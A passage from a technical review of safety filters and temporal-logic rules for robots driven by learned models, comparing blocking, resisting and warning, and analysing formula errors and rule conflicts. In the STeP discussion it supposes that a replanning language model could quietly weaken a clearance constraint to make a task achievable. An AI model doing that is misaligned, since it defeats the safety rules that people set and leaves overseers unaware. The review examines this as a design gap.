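In the test, a person moved the arm with a virtual-reality headset. The filter predicted the result of the person's command fifteen times a second. It passed the command if the value of that result was above 0.3 and otherwise replaced it with one from a learned safety policy. This is the least-restrictive scheme, implemented with learned components.

| What the person did | What the filter did |
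|---|---|
| Gripped the closed end and pulled up sharply | Overrode the pull |
| Gripped the closed end and moved the bag from side to side | Slowed the motion |
| Gripped the open end and lifted | Let the motion through |

The filter can only pass a command or replace it, so the slowing in the middle case presumably came from replacing some commands and passing others. To the operator, this would feel more like resistance than a block.

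Nakamura and colleagues report these results as demonstrations, without counts, but they do give counts for a learned policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter also stopped a recorded unsafe motion with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer than the Skittles bags in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value can all be wrong.

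They also tested a world model with incomplete experience, trained only on driving straight and turning left in a simulated driving task. The resulting filter treated states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid the obstacle. A driver who could see that the right turn was available would find that the filter intervened too early.

The operator can read an STL rule and object to it, but somebody has to be able to write it, and "the sweets are about to fall out" has no obvious formula. One could combine the methods by using the learned value as a predicate inside an STL rule. The rule would then be readable, but its result would be no more reliable than the learned value.

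### A driver who breaks the rule to avoid a worse danger

Suppose a car has to stay at least 10 metres behind the car in front. It is exactly 10 metres behind, and both are travelling at 20 metres per second. A lorry 5 metres behind it is doing 25 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared. Before the lorry has slowed to 20, it will gain

5² / (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres

on the car. The driver must therefore move up by at least 1.25 metres to avoid being hit, which breaks the distance rule. A filter that has no information about the lorry will refuse.

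In the opposite case, the corridor robot is moving at 1 metre per second and is 0.6 metres from its stop line. The line is half a metre from a person the driver has not seen, and the driver keeps asking for full acceleration.

The table compares three policies. Under "Block", the filter has full control over forbidden commands. Under "Resist", a forbidden acceleration is applied at half strength. "Warn" leaves the command unchanged. The car's driver asks for an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and eases off once the lorry is no longer gaining.

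| Policy | Car and lorry | Robot and unseen person |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The lorry hits the car after 1.4 s | The robot stops at the line |
| Resist | The lorry misses by 0.8 m | The robot hits the person at 1.4 m/s |
| Warn | The lorry misses by 1.9 m | The robot hits the person at 1.8 m/s, unless the driver reacts |

Blocking is the only policy that protects the person in the corridor whatever the driver does. It is also the right policy for an unconscious pilot. But it enforces the written rule even when the rule leaves something out, and no rulebook can list every danger on a road. A false sensor reading causes the same problem, because the driver can see that the road is clear but cannot make the car move.

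Resistance makes the intervention hard to miss but still lets a determined driver through. It works if the driver notices the resistance and looks again in response. If the driver pushes harder, as in the corridor, the robot still reaches the person. There is also no proof that the rule will hold, because the outcome again depends on what the driver does.

Warnings let drivers use everything they know, but they work only if the driver is attentive and has time to act. The STL-U monitor gave 1.5 to 1.7 seconds of warning on average, so a driver who takes a second to respond would have about half a second left to act. Drivers could also learn to ignore real warnings if false alarms are frequent.

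The experiments above give little direct evidence on how people respond to being overruled. Dong and colleagues used simulated drivers, who cannot grow to rely on a controller or learn to fight it. Nakamura and colleagues showed that a filter can correct a person's movements, but did not measure how the person adapted. To choose between blocking and resistance for a particular robot, a designer would need trials in which operators experience both correct and mistaken interventions.

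Part of the conflict comes from how engineers write the rules. Keeping 10 metres away is a means of avoiding collisions, and a short breach may do no harm. In the lorry example, half-strength acceleration followed by equally gentle braking leaves the car about 7.2 metres behind the one in front. An STL rule can allow for this. With g as the gap in metres, it could read

always (g ≥ 3) and always (g < 10 → eventually[0,10] (g ≥ 10))

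The filter blocks any command that would make a gap below 3 metres unavoidable. Between 3 and 10 metres, it allows any command, provided the gap can still return to 10 metres within 10 seconds. The driver can therefore escape the lorry without switching anything off, and the filter can still override the driver to prevent a collision with the car in front.

The rule also lets an impatient driver follow closely for a few seconds. An engineer could shorten the time limit, or rank the rules so that a driver may break one only to follow a more important one. The corridor robot should have much less freedom, because the person in front of it would be the one harmed and has no say in what the driver does.

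## Rules over commands from learned models

Suppose a robot arm has to clear a table while keeping its gripper at least 10 centimetres from a glass. For such a robot, "using STL with a learned model" may mean any of three arrangements, and a mistake by the model has different consequences in each.

| Arrangement | Role of the formula | If the learned model makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A program checks the model's actions against the formula and changes or removes those that would break it | The robot still obeys the rule, as long as the filter's measurements and its model of the robot are right |
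| Trained input | The model receives the formula along with the images and the instruction | The robot may break the rule |
| Model-written formula | The model turns an instruction into a formula, and a planner looks for motions that satisfy it | The planner may carry out the wrong rule |

Only the filter limits what the robot does when the model errs. The other two arrangements can make violations less common, and a designer can add a filter to either.

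### A barrier function made from a formula

*Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Fawn and Scheutz, 2025) turns an STL formula into a barrier function, which limits the robot's commands according to its position. The function filters commands from any policy whose output a program can convert into a velocity.

Their formulas describe rectangles on a table top. A formula can join limits on the coordinates x and y with "and", and put a single "always" or "eventually" in front. It cannot contain "or" or nested timed operators. From the formula, a program derives a goal region and a forbidden region, then computes a function V on a grid:

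- V is 0 in every goal cell.
- V is 1 in every forbidden cell.
- In every other cell, V is the average of its neighbours. The program repeats the averaging until the values settle.

The averaging solves Laplace's equation, which also describes the steady temperature of a metal plate. If the obstacles were hot and the goal cold, V would be the temperature, and a robot that always moved towards colder places would avoid the obstacles and approach the goal.

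A velocity u passes the filter if

∇V · u ≤ −kV

where ∇V is the slope of V and k is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which V changes as the robot moves. Because V must keep falling, it can never climb to 1, the value at an obstacle. If the policy's velocity fails the test, the filter sends the closest velocity that passes.

Suppose the goal and an obstacle are 40 centimetres apart, the gripper is halfway between them, and k is 0.5 per second. V rises evenly from 0 at the goal to 1 at the obstacle, so the inequality requires the gripper to approach the goal at 10 centimetres per second or faster. If the policy commands a stop, the filter instead moves the gripper toward the goal at 10 centimetres per second. The filter therefore enforces progress as well as safety, which is a problem if there was a good reason to stop. Using 1 − V as an ordinary barrier function would keep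 the gripper away from obstacles and let it stop, but would no longer guarantee progress.

The inequality can also be impossible to satisfy. Fawn and Scheutz say that V is never flat in the safe region, but Laplace's equation rules out only peaks and dips. Suppose the edge of the table is also forbidden and the layout is symmetrical. On the line behind an obstacle, V falls from 1 and then rises back to 1 at the edge. At the lowest point on that line, V has no slope in any direction, so no velocity can make it fall. Close to that point, the arm would have to move faster than any arm can.

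The inequality also doesn't contain a deadline. At the slowest permitted speed, the gripper in the example halves its distance to the goal every 1.4 seconds and never reaches it. A rule such as "eventually[0,10]" gives the filter a goal, but the filter doesn't ensure that the gripper gets there within 10 seconds.

In a small demonstration, Fawn and Scheutz trained a policy by reinforcement learning to push a virtual cube across an empty surface, then used it to move a simulated arm across a table with obstacles. They report that initial trials succeeded but give no counts, and they say a quantitative evaluation is still needed. The filter checks only the position of the arm's end in the plane, so it would not stop the elbow from hitting something.

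### Removing actions that would make the rule impossible

A filter for deadlines has to look further ahead. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) presents one for models that choose from a short list of actions, such as "move ahead 0.2 metres" or "turn left 30 degrees". At each step, the model assigns a probability to every action, and the robot picks one at random according to those probabilities.

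The filter relies on a second policy that can satisfy the formula. For each action on the list, a program simulates taking that action and then following the second policy until the formula's horizon. If the complete trace has positive robustness, the action stays on the list. Otherwise the program sets the action's probability to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

For example, a robot may have to reach its charger within 60 steps while it looks for a television remote. Suppose the model gives "ahead" a probability of 0.6, "left" 0.3 and "right" 0.1, but one more step ahead would leave the charger too far away to reach in time. The filter removes "ahead" and raises "left" to 0.75 and "right" to 0.25. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that this is the smallest possible change to the probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They contrast their method with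 SafeDec, an earlier filter that predicts only one step ahead. That is enough for "always" rules that a program can check locally, but not for the charger's deadline.

The test is like the one in the value-function filter, but it uses a fixed second policy instead of the best possible strategy. This filter may therefore remove an action even when a better strategy could have succeeded after it.

The proof of safety holds for any learned model, provided that the simulation matches the real robot exactly and the second policy can satisfy the formula from the starting state. In the main test, a simulated household robot received the instruction "find a laptop". The rule required it to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. Yüksel and Aksaray ran three models with each of two second policies, 200 times per combination.

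| Laptop found | SPOC | PoliFormer | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 81.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter with the first second policy | 71.5% | 97.5% | 99% |
| Filter with the other second policy | 59% | 85% | 95.5% |

Every filtered run satisfied the rule, and no unfiltered run did. The failures without the filter were inevitable because nobody had given those models the rule. The proof predicts a perfect score with the filter when the simulation is exact, so the result shows that the program works as designed, but not how well the filter would work if the wheels slipped.

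SPOC, which was trained only by imitation, lost the most task performance. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to its own mistakes, which may explain why the other two models lost less when diverted.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* reports the same difficulty on a real arm, using a barrier-function filter and a plain collision rule instead of an STL formula. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. Every run ended in a collision without the filter, and none did with it. But with the filter, the VLA π0.5 completed its task in only 5% of runs, and GR00T N1.5, another VLA, did so in 40%. Retraining both models on demonstrations that followed more varied paths raised safe completion to between 65% and 90%.

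Without the filter, the retrained π0.5 models avoided collisions in only 80% or 65% of runs with familiar obstacles, depending on the demonstrations used. With unfamiliar obstacles, the figures were 50% and 35%. Training had made the filter less disruptive but could not replace it.

### Training a model to follow formulas

In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to take an STL formula as an extra input, so a user can change the rule without retraining the model. A small network converts the formula into numbers that the VLA can process. The network learns this by predicting the robustness of recorded traces, which encourages it to represent the formula's thresholds and time limits.

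The researchers recorded 3,000 flights of a simulated quadcopter through ten warehouse scenes. They generated formulas from 90 templates and ran a monitor to find out which flights satisfied which formulas. Training then had two stages:

- The model imitated flights that satisfied the formula it received.
- It compared matched flights, one that satisfied the formula and one that broke it, with the same task and a similar start. The training made the first flight's actions more likely relative to the second's.

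In the second stage, a model could widen the gap by getting worse at reproducing both flights, as long as it got worse faster on the bad one. To prevent this, training also penalised the model whenever it reproduced the good flight less accurately than it had at the end of the first stage.

| | Formulas used in training | New thresholds and times | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula satisfied, model without formula input | 41.3% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
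| Formula satisfied, imitation only | 61.7% | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| Formula satisfied, Logic-VLA | 82.0% | 74.8% | 82.0% |
| Logic-VLA's lowest robustness | −1.62 | −3.79 | −2.46 |
| Navigation task completed, Logic-VLA | 89.0% | 92.2% | 87.5% |

Between 18% and 25% of Logic-VLA's flights still broke the rule, some by a wide margin. Every predicate compares one of the drone's coordinates with a fixed number, so the robustness is a distance. If the units are metres, the worst flight missed its requirement by almost 4 metres.

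The table also makes Logic-VLA look better at following new formulas than it is. A model that never received the formulas still satisfied more than half of the ones with new structures, so these were easier to satisfy by accident. Logic-VLA's satisfaction rate was about 41 percentage points higher than that model's on formulas used in training, but only about 25 points higher on new ones. Wang and colleagues report obedience and task completion separately, so the share of flights that achieved both could be anywhere from 71% to 82% for the formulas used in training.

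They also tried a more direct method, adding robustness to the training objective as a reward. The resulting model satisfied 76.2% of the formulas used in training but completed only 68.5% of its navigation tasks. Doubling the reward raised the share of formulas satisfied to 78.8% but cut task completion to 45%. Average robustness rose to 2.33, compared with 0.81 for Logic-VLA, so the drone was keeping larger margins than the rules required at the expense of its task.

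Training can lower Logic-VLA's violation rate but can't rule out violations, because nothing checks the model's actions before the drone carries them out. One remedy is to generate many motions and pick one that satisfies the formula. *Vision-TL-Action* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this could work for a model that plans whole motions from images and a formula. In tasks for a simulated Panda arm, a single motion satisfied the formula 3.39% of the time. When the model generated 1,024 motions per task, at least one satisfied it in 67.45% of tasks.

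The researchers obtained the higher figure by using the simulator's exact geometry to identify the satisfactory motions. They acknowledge that a usable robot would need another way to rank the candidates. A reliable checker could filter them, but in about a third of the tasks it would have found none to accept.

### Formulas written by a language model

STeP, a system for robot arms by Torshizi and colleagues, uses the learned model differently. A vision-language model, GPT-5.4 in their tests, writes an STL formula based on the instruction and the scene. A conventional planner moves the arm, and a learned network suggests how to grasp objects.

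The language model must build the formula from a fixed library of predicates, such as "the gripper holds this object" or "the object is over its goal". It fills in the objects and thresholds. The resulting formula contains persistent constraints, which apply throughout the task, and a series of goals with time windows. For "put the cup in the drawer and stay clear of the glass", it could be

always[0,60] (distance to the glass ≥ 0.1)
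and eventually[0,20] (drawer open)
and eventually[20,40] (cup grasped)
and eventually[40,60] (cup in the drawer)

A program splits this into three subtasks and copies the "always" part into each. The controller works on one subtask at a time, so without the copies it would apply the rule about the glass only during the first subtask. A fixed table then assigns a skill to each goal, such as "pick" for "cup grasped".

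For each subtask, a planner finds a collision-free path to the target. Ten times a second, the controller looks 1.6 seconds ahead and searches for commands with the lowest value of

distance from the path + effort − λ × robustness

where λ is a positive weight. It carries out the first command and searches again. The robustness term lets the arm leave the path when doing so satisfies the formula by a larger margin.

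A monitor computes the robustness of the current subtask as the arm moves and starts the next subtask when the goal is satisfied. It calls the language model again if the robustness of a persistent constraint falls below a threshold, if a failure such as a slipping object occurs, or if a goal's time window ends before the arm reaches the goal. The threshold does not apply to ordinary goals, because their robustness is negative until the arm reaches them.

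The language model then receives the original formula, the previous plan and a log of recent images, robot states and robustness values. In one test, it had to close a drawer blocked by a ketchup bottle. The log showed that the drawer had moved part of the way and then stopped at the same position. From the log and a new image, the model could infer that it had to remove the bottle first.

### Why a reward for robustness guarantees nothing

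The controller weighs robustness against other goals, so it can break a rule to make a movement shorter or easier. For example, it might move the arm directly past the glass, 2 centimetres closer than the rule allows, rather than take a detour that clears the limit by 1 centimetre.

| | Path and effort | Robustness | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
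| Detour | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The controller chooses the direct movement and breaks the rule when λ = 1, but takes the detour when λ = 10. If the detour's path and effort terms added up to 0.40, however, its total would be 0.30, and the controller would break the rule again. A very large λ makes such violations rarer, but it can also make the arm keep more margin than it needs and do its task less well, as happened with the drone.

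A hard constraint would always exclude the direct movement. The designer would then have to ensure that a permitted movement always exists, which is the purpose of the persistently safe set in Baird and Coogan's filter. STeP has no such set, and its controller cannot account for anything more than 1.6 seconds ahead. Torshizi and colleagues acknowledge that distant deadlines have little influence on the controller and that it has limited ability to catch up after a delay.

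The controller also predicts only the robot's own motion. It reuses the latest observation of the surroundings, so for the next 1.6 seconds it treats a hand reaching across the table as still. The monitor detects when the hand gets too close, but it then calls a language model for a new plan, which is a slow response to a moving hand.

### What the 80% measures

To test STeP, Torshizi and colleagues added constraints to 49 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The constraints covered distances, forbidden areas, order, waiting and deadlines. A run counted as a safe success if the arm completed the task without violating any constraint.

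| | Task completed | A constraint violated | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |
| Same system without STL | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives SmolVLA's violation rate as 66%, but the separate results for each kind of constraint add up to 53%. The percentages suggest that STeP attempted each task only once, which would make its score 39 out of 49. A sample of that size is enough to establish a large difference overall, but not to compare results on smaller groups, such as the eight tasks about order.

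The comparison with SmolVLA, a small VLA, reveals little about STL because SmolVLA works from images and moves the arm directly, while STeP has a larger language model, a path planner and exact information about the scene. The version of STeP without STL is a better comparison because it keeps the same language model, predicates and controller, but the language model writes a cost function instead of a formula.

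Even that comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect on the arm's movements. The version without STL completed only 27% of the tasks even when violations did not count, so most of its runs failed for reasons other than a broken constraint. Removing the formula also removed the subtasks derived from it and the robustness values in the log. The rise from 20% to 80% therefore supports STL as a way to organise the whole system. Measuring the benefit of the robustness reward alone would require keeping the formula and the subtasks and setting λ to zero.

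In the blocked-drawer test, STeP succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when the language model received the log, and in 4 of 20 when it did not. Both versions used STL, so the difference measures the value of the log. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty.

In all the simulated results, STeP benefits from exact object positions, which it reads from the simulator. If the formula requires 10 centimetres of clearance and the planner leaves 11, the arm keeps the rule. If a camera misplaced the glass by 3 centimetres, the same plan could break the rule, and the monitor would still report success. The version without STL also had exact positions, so the comparison is fair, but STeP would probably score below 80% on the same tasks with a camera.

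Torshizi and colleagues also tested STeP on a real UR3e arm with a depth camera. STeP succeeded safely more often than the version without STL in all four kinds of task, with the largest gain, 45 percentage points, in handling fragile objects. This is better evidence that STL's benefit does not depend on perfect position data.

### When the model writes its own constraints

If the language model mistranslates the instruction, the rest of STeP follows the wrong formula. Suppose there are two glasses on the table and the model writes the clearance rule for the wrong one. The planner keeps the arm away from that glass, the monitor reports an ample margin, and the arm knocks over the other glass. No component compares the formula with what the user meant. The published 20% violation rate does not separate runs with a wrong formula from runs in which the arm failed to follow a correct one.

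The fixed predicate library prevents some of the mistakes a language model can make when it writes rules. Torshizi and colleagues considered letting the model write code for new predicates, as some other systems do, but chose the library so that people can test every predicate in advance, for example by checking that "distance to the glass" measures what its name suggests. The model also cannot invent a predicate that is always true. It can still choose the wrong glass, write 1 centimetre instead of 10, or leave out the rule altogether. The library also limits the robot to tasks that its designers anticipated.

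Replanning can also introduce errors. When the arm cannot satisfy a formula, the language model receives that formula and may produce a new one. If the clearance rule made the task impossible, the model could easily make it possible by reducing the required clearance. The new plan is supposed to stay within the original specification, but the paper describes no check that would stop the model from weakening a constraint.

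A collision filter can fail because of an error in the model whose commands it checks. *Your Model Already Knows* describes a filter that uses the VLA's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence the model's output, to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. This avoids the need for a separate vision model, but if the VLA attends to the wrong object, the filter may treat an obstacle as the target and let the robot touch it.

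Yüksel and Aksaray avoid the circularity by giving the learned model only the instruction and having somebody else supply the formula. A system like STeP could do the same for its most important rules. A person would write those rules once, and a program would join them with "and" to whatever the language model writes. Because a condition added with "and" can't permit any new motions, a mistake in the model's part could make the task impossible or leave out something the user wanted, but it could not permit anything the person's rules forbid. This would protect the glass only if the controller enforced those rules as hard constraints.

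## Writing the rules and ranking them when they conflict

Even when a person writes the rule by hand, a monitor or filter enforces the formula, which may differ from what the author meant. Take the instruction "if a person comes within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds, slow down within half a second". With d as the distance to the person and v as the robot's speed, both of these formulas seem to express it:

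A: always[0,10] (d < 1.5 → eventually[0,0.5] (v ≤ 0.25))

B: (eventually[0,10] (d < 1.5)) → eventually[0,0.5] (v ≤ 0.25)

The half second in B starts at time 0, because the brackets close before the arrow, while in A it starts whenever the person is near. This difference is easy to miss when B is read aloud as "if a person comes near at some time in the first 10 seconds, the robot is slow within half a second".

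| Run | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts at rest, speeds up to 1 m/s and passes a person at second 6 without slowing | Broken | Satisfied |
| The robot starts at 1 m/s, meets a person at second 6, slows to 0.2 m/s within half a second and stays slow | Satisfied | Broken |

A filter enforcing B would let a robot that starts at rest do anything afterwards. To keep the comparison simple, A leaves out the inner "always" of the earlier slow-down rule.

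### A condition that never occurs

An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose the distance threshold in A is in metres, but the robot's software publishes the distance d in centimetres. When the robot passes somebody 1 metre away at full speed, d is 100, so the condition d < 1.5 is false. The monitor reports that the robot kept the rule, with a robustness of 98.5.

Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant described the problem in 1994 as "antecedent failure". *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives a test for it that works on recorded signals. A program writes a second formula, which states that the condition never occurs. For A, this is

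always[0,10] (d ≥ 1.5)

Any run that satisfies the second formula satisfies A vacuously. A few such runs are normal, because people do not come near on every trip. If every run in a busy corridor is vacuous, the units, the sensor or the formula is probably wrong. The test would not expose the mistake in B, because a person does come near in the first run in the table, so B's condition occurs.

### Can people check a formula by reading it?

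Researchers often recommend temporal logic because, they say, people can read it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone except the people who wrote the paper.

They ran a test with 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers and some from research groups that work on formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases drawn at random from 60. A case showed the starting positions and an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and participants chose one of three answers:

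- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
- Some plans satisfy the specification but lose.

The specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants first answered practice questions with feedback, and earned more for correct answers.

On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always chose the first answer would score 50% on average.

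Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. For a robot, wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous error, because the approved rule permits harm. Somebody could approve B in the same way, by picturing a robot that slows down when a person appears.

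People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. Neither the length of the formulas nor their depth of nesting had a significant effect, although the longest formula had only 49 symbols. A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried active learning and found that people still had difficulty with the logic.

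The game was harder than checking one short rule against one's own intention, so the 45% does not apply directly to engineers reviewing a rulebook. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study of LTL, in which people judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Those participants scored higher, but they had some training and only two answers to choose from. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs beside the specification. For B, the run past the person at 1 metre per second would reveal the mistake at once.

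### Translating English into STL

Many researchers have tried to automate the writing of rules. *DeepSTL* (2021) trained a neural network on synthetic pairs of English sentences and formulas, using a vocabulary of only 265 English words. On new sentences of the same kind, 98.7% of tokens (names, numbers and symbols) matched the reference formula at the same position, compared with 71.2% on 14 requirements from published sources.

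Large language models are now the most common way to translate natural language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces KGST, in which a small model drafts a formula and GPT-4 revises it using five similar examples. The paper also introduces STL-DivEn, a more varied set of 16,000 natural-language descriptions paired with formulas.

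*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asks the user one set of questions to fill in missing details, such as how soon "soon" is, and another to settle phrases with two meanings. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to call other programs for arithmetic and unit conversion, so that "10,000 ft" becomes 3,048 metres. Its benchmark, STL-Bench, contains many requirements that need such calculations.

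| System and test sentences | Match with the reference formula | Other check |
|---|---|---|
| KGST, DeepSTL sentences | 45.4% of tokens | People judged 54.6% correct |
| KGST, STL-DivEn | 55.9% of tokens | People judged 62.4% correct |
| ClarifySTL, DeepSTL sentences | 67.1% of tokens | Same verdict on 82.7% of sampled traces |
| ClarifySTL, STL-DivEn | 70.7% of tokens | Same verdict on 84.9% of sampled traces |
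| ReasonSTL without tools, DeepSTL sentences | 81.4% of whole formulas | – |
| ReasonSTL, STL-Bench in English | 51% of whole formulas | People judged 53% correct |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In the KGST paper, the DeepSTL network scored 20% on the kind of sentence it was built to translate, compared with 98.7% originally. The paper trained it on 14,000 pairs instead of 97,200, which may explain part of the drop. ClarifySTL also had help that the other systems lacked, since people with at least three years of STL experience answered its questions.

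Close to half of the formulas were wrong on the more realistic requirements in STL-Bench. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, also got only 53% right by human judgement. Newer models may do better, but with error rates near this, an engineer has to check every formula.

A translator can get "always" and "eventually" right and still attach the limit to the wrong sensor. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing translators either assume somebody has already linked the words to the robot's signals or often translate wrongly when they have to make those links themselves.

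Clear English does not guarantee a correct formula either. In ClarifySTL's own worked example, the user explains that a 30-second period starts when signal x₁ first exceeds 0.2, at some time between seconds 10 and 150. The final formula is

(eventually[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2)) → always[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)

This repeats the mistake in B. The 30 seconds start at time 0, before the formula begins to check x₁. The user also asked for x₂ to decrease by 0.5, but the formula requires it to be below 0.5.

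### Similar formulas with different meanings

Suppose the reference is "v ≤ 0.25". The translation "0.25 ≥ v" means the same but matches none of the three tokens by position, while "v ≥ 0.25" matches two and means nearly the opposite. *RESTL* (2025) illustrates the measure with a formula that uses the wrong signal and still scores 12 out of 13.

Ye and colleagues' stricter measure compares the structure of whole formulas and ignores the order of parts joined by "and" or "or". It gives no partial credit but still rejects correct formulas that are written differently. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26% on this measure in English, half its score when people judged the meaning of a sample of its formulas.

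The reference formula may capture only one of two reasonable readings. In an example from the KGST paper, a robot that detects an obstacle must stay at least 1.5 metres away "for at least 30 consecutive seconds within the next 50 seconds". The reference formula uses eventually[0,50] always[0,30], which lets the 30 seconds begin as late as second 50 and end at second 80. Someone who thinks the 30 seconds must end by second 50 would write eventually[0,20] always[0,30] instead. A comparison with the reference would count that as an error.

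Two formulas have the same meaning if exactly the same traces satisfy both. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) scores translations into LTL by this definition, using a program called Spot to check equivalence. ClarifySTL approximates this check for STL by using sampled traces, so the result depends on the sample. For example, A and B agree on every trace in which nobody comes near, so if 90 of 100 sampled traces are like that, they agree on at least 90% of the sample.

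A more reliable check would search for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. The mixed-integer encoding that Baird and Coogan use for planning could do this for sampled signals, linear predicates and limited time. If the search finds a trace, the author can use it to decide which formula is right. If it finds none within the robot's possible range of signals, the two formulas are interchangeable for that robot.

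### A rule from a safety standard

Engineers can also take a rule from an official standard, but they still have to make several choices. Speed and separation monitoring requires an industrial robot to stop before a person can reach it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 introduced the distance formula. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved it into a binding annex. The protective separation distance is

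S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms are:

- v_h and v_r, the speeds of the person and the robot
- T_r and T_s, the robot's reaction time and stopping time
- S_s, the distance the robot covers while stopping
- C, an allowance for how far a body part can reach into the area before the sensor detects it
- Z_d and Z_r, the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

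*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates S for a UR10e robot arm. With a robot speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres, S is 0.236 metres. This figure leaves out C and Z_d, which depend on the sensor. The stopping distance also looks too short. An arm that brakes steadily from 5 metres per second to a stop in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres, which would raise S to 0.436 metres.

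The equation gives a distance, and an engineer still has to build a timed rule around it. Two candidates are

always (d ≥ S)

always (d < S → eventually[0,T_r+T_s] (v_r = 0))

A parked robot breaks the first rule when somebody walks up to it. The second rule allows this, but it also lets the robot move in short bursts beside the person if it stops often enough. Neither rule specifies when the robot may start again, so a person standing near the limit could make it stop and start repeatedly.

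The rule writer must also choose how to measure the distance d. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) compares a stop zone measured from the robot's base with distances between pairs of points, such as the person's head and a point on the robot's arm. The second method restricts the robot less, so the same scene can break the rule under one definition but not the other.

The formula also depends on the person's speed. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reports that factories typically do not measure it. When they do not, the formula uses a default of 1.6 metres per second. In the UR10e example, somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 0.31 metres before the arm stopped, but the default allows for only 0.17 metres.

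Satisfying the STL rule would not by itself show that a robot complies with the standard. The 2025 revision ties this kind of monitoring more closely to functional safety, which concerns whether the protective equipment works reliably.

### Two rules that cannot both hold

Rules that are each correct can still conflict. Suppose a robot stands in a doorway and a trolley behind it prevents it from reversing. It must move forward 1 metre to clear the doorway, but a person is standing still 1.2 metres in front of it. If s is the distance the robot has moved, the rules are

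always[0,10] (1.2 − s ≥ 0.5)

eventually[0,10] (s ≥ 1)

At the robot's furthest point, the distance rule has robustness 0.7 − s and the doorway rule has robustness s − 1. These always add up to −0.3, so at least one rule must fail. A filter that treats both as hard constraints finds no permitted plan.

A controller that maximises the robustness of the two rules joined by "and" makes the smaller margin as large as possible. It moves the robot 0.85 metres, which leaves both margins at −0.15. The robot then stands too close to the person and still blocks the doorway.

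Weighted relaxation lets the program break rules, with a penalty for each violation. The penalty is the size of the violation multiplied by that rule's weight, and the program picks the plan with the lowest total penalty. Ranking replaces the weights with an order of importance. The program first finds the plans that break the top rule least, then picks from those the one that breaks the second rule least.

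| Method | Distance moved | Gap to the person | Length still in the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the smaller margin | 0.85 m | 0.35 m | 0.15 m |
| Weights of 9 for distance and 1 for the doorway | 0.70 m | 0.50 m | 0.30 m |
| The same weights on squared violations | 0.73 m | 0.47 m | 0.27 m |
| Ranked, distance first | 0.70 m | 0.50 m | 0.30 m |
| Ranked, doorway first | 1.00 m | 0.20 m | 0 m |

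Squaring the violations makes very small ones almost free. The robot therefore breaks the distance rule slightly, however large its weight.

### What happens to the guarantee

As with STeP's weighted reward for robustness, weights do not guarantee that the robot will follow any particular rule, and adding a rule can change which ones it breaks even if the existing rules and weights stay the same. Suppose the distance rule has a weight of 3, the doorway rule has a weight of 2, and violations are not squared. The robot keeps its distance. An engineer then adds a delivery rule, also with a weight of 2, that requires the same metre of movement. Each centimetre forward now adds 3 to the penalty for breaking the distance rule and removes 4 from the combined penalty for the other two, so the robot moves the full metre and stops 20 centimetres from the person.

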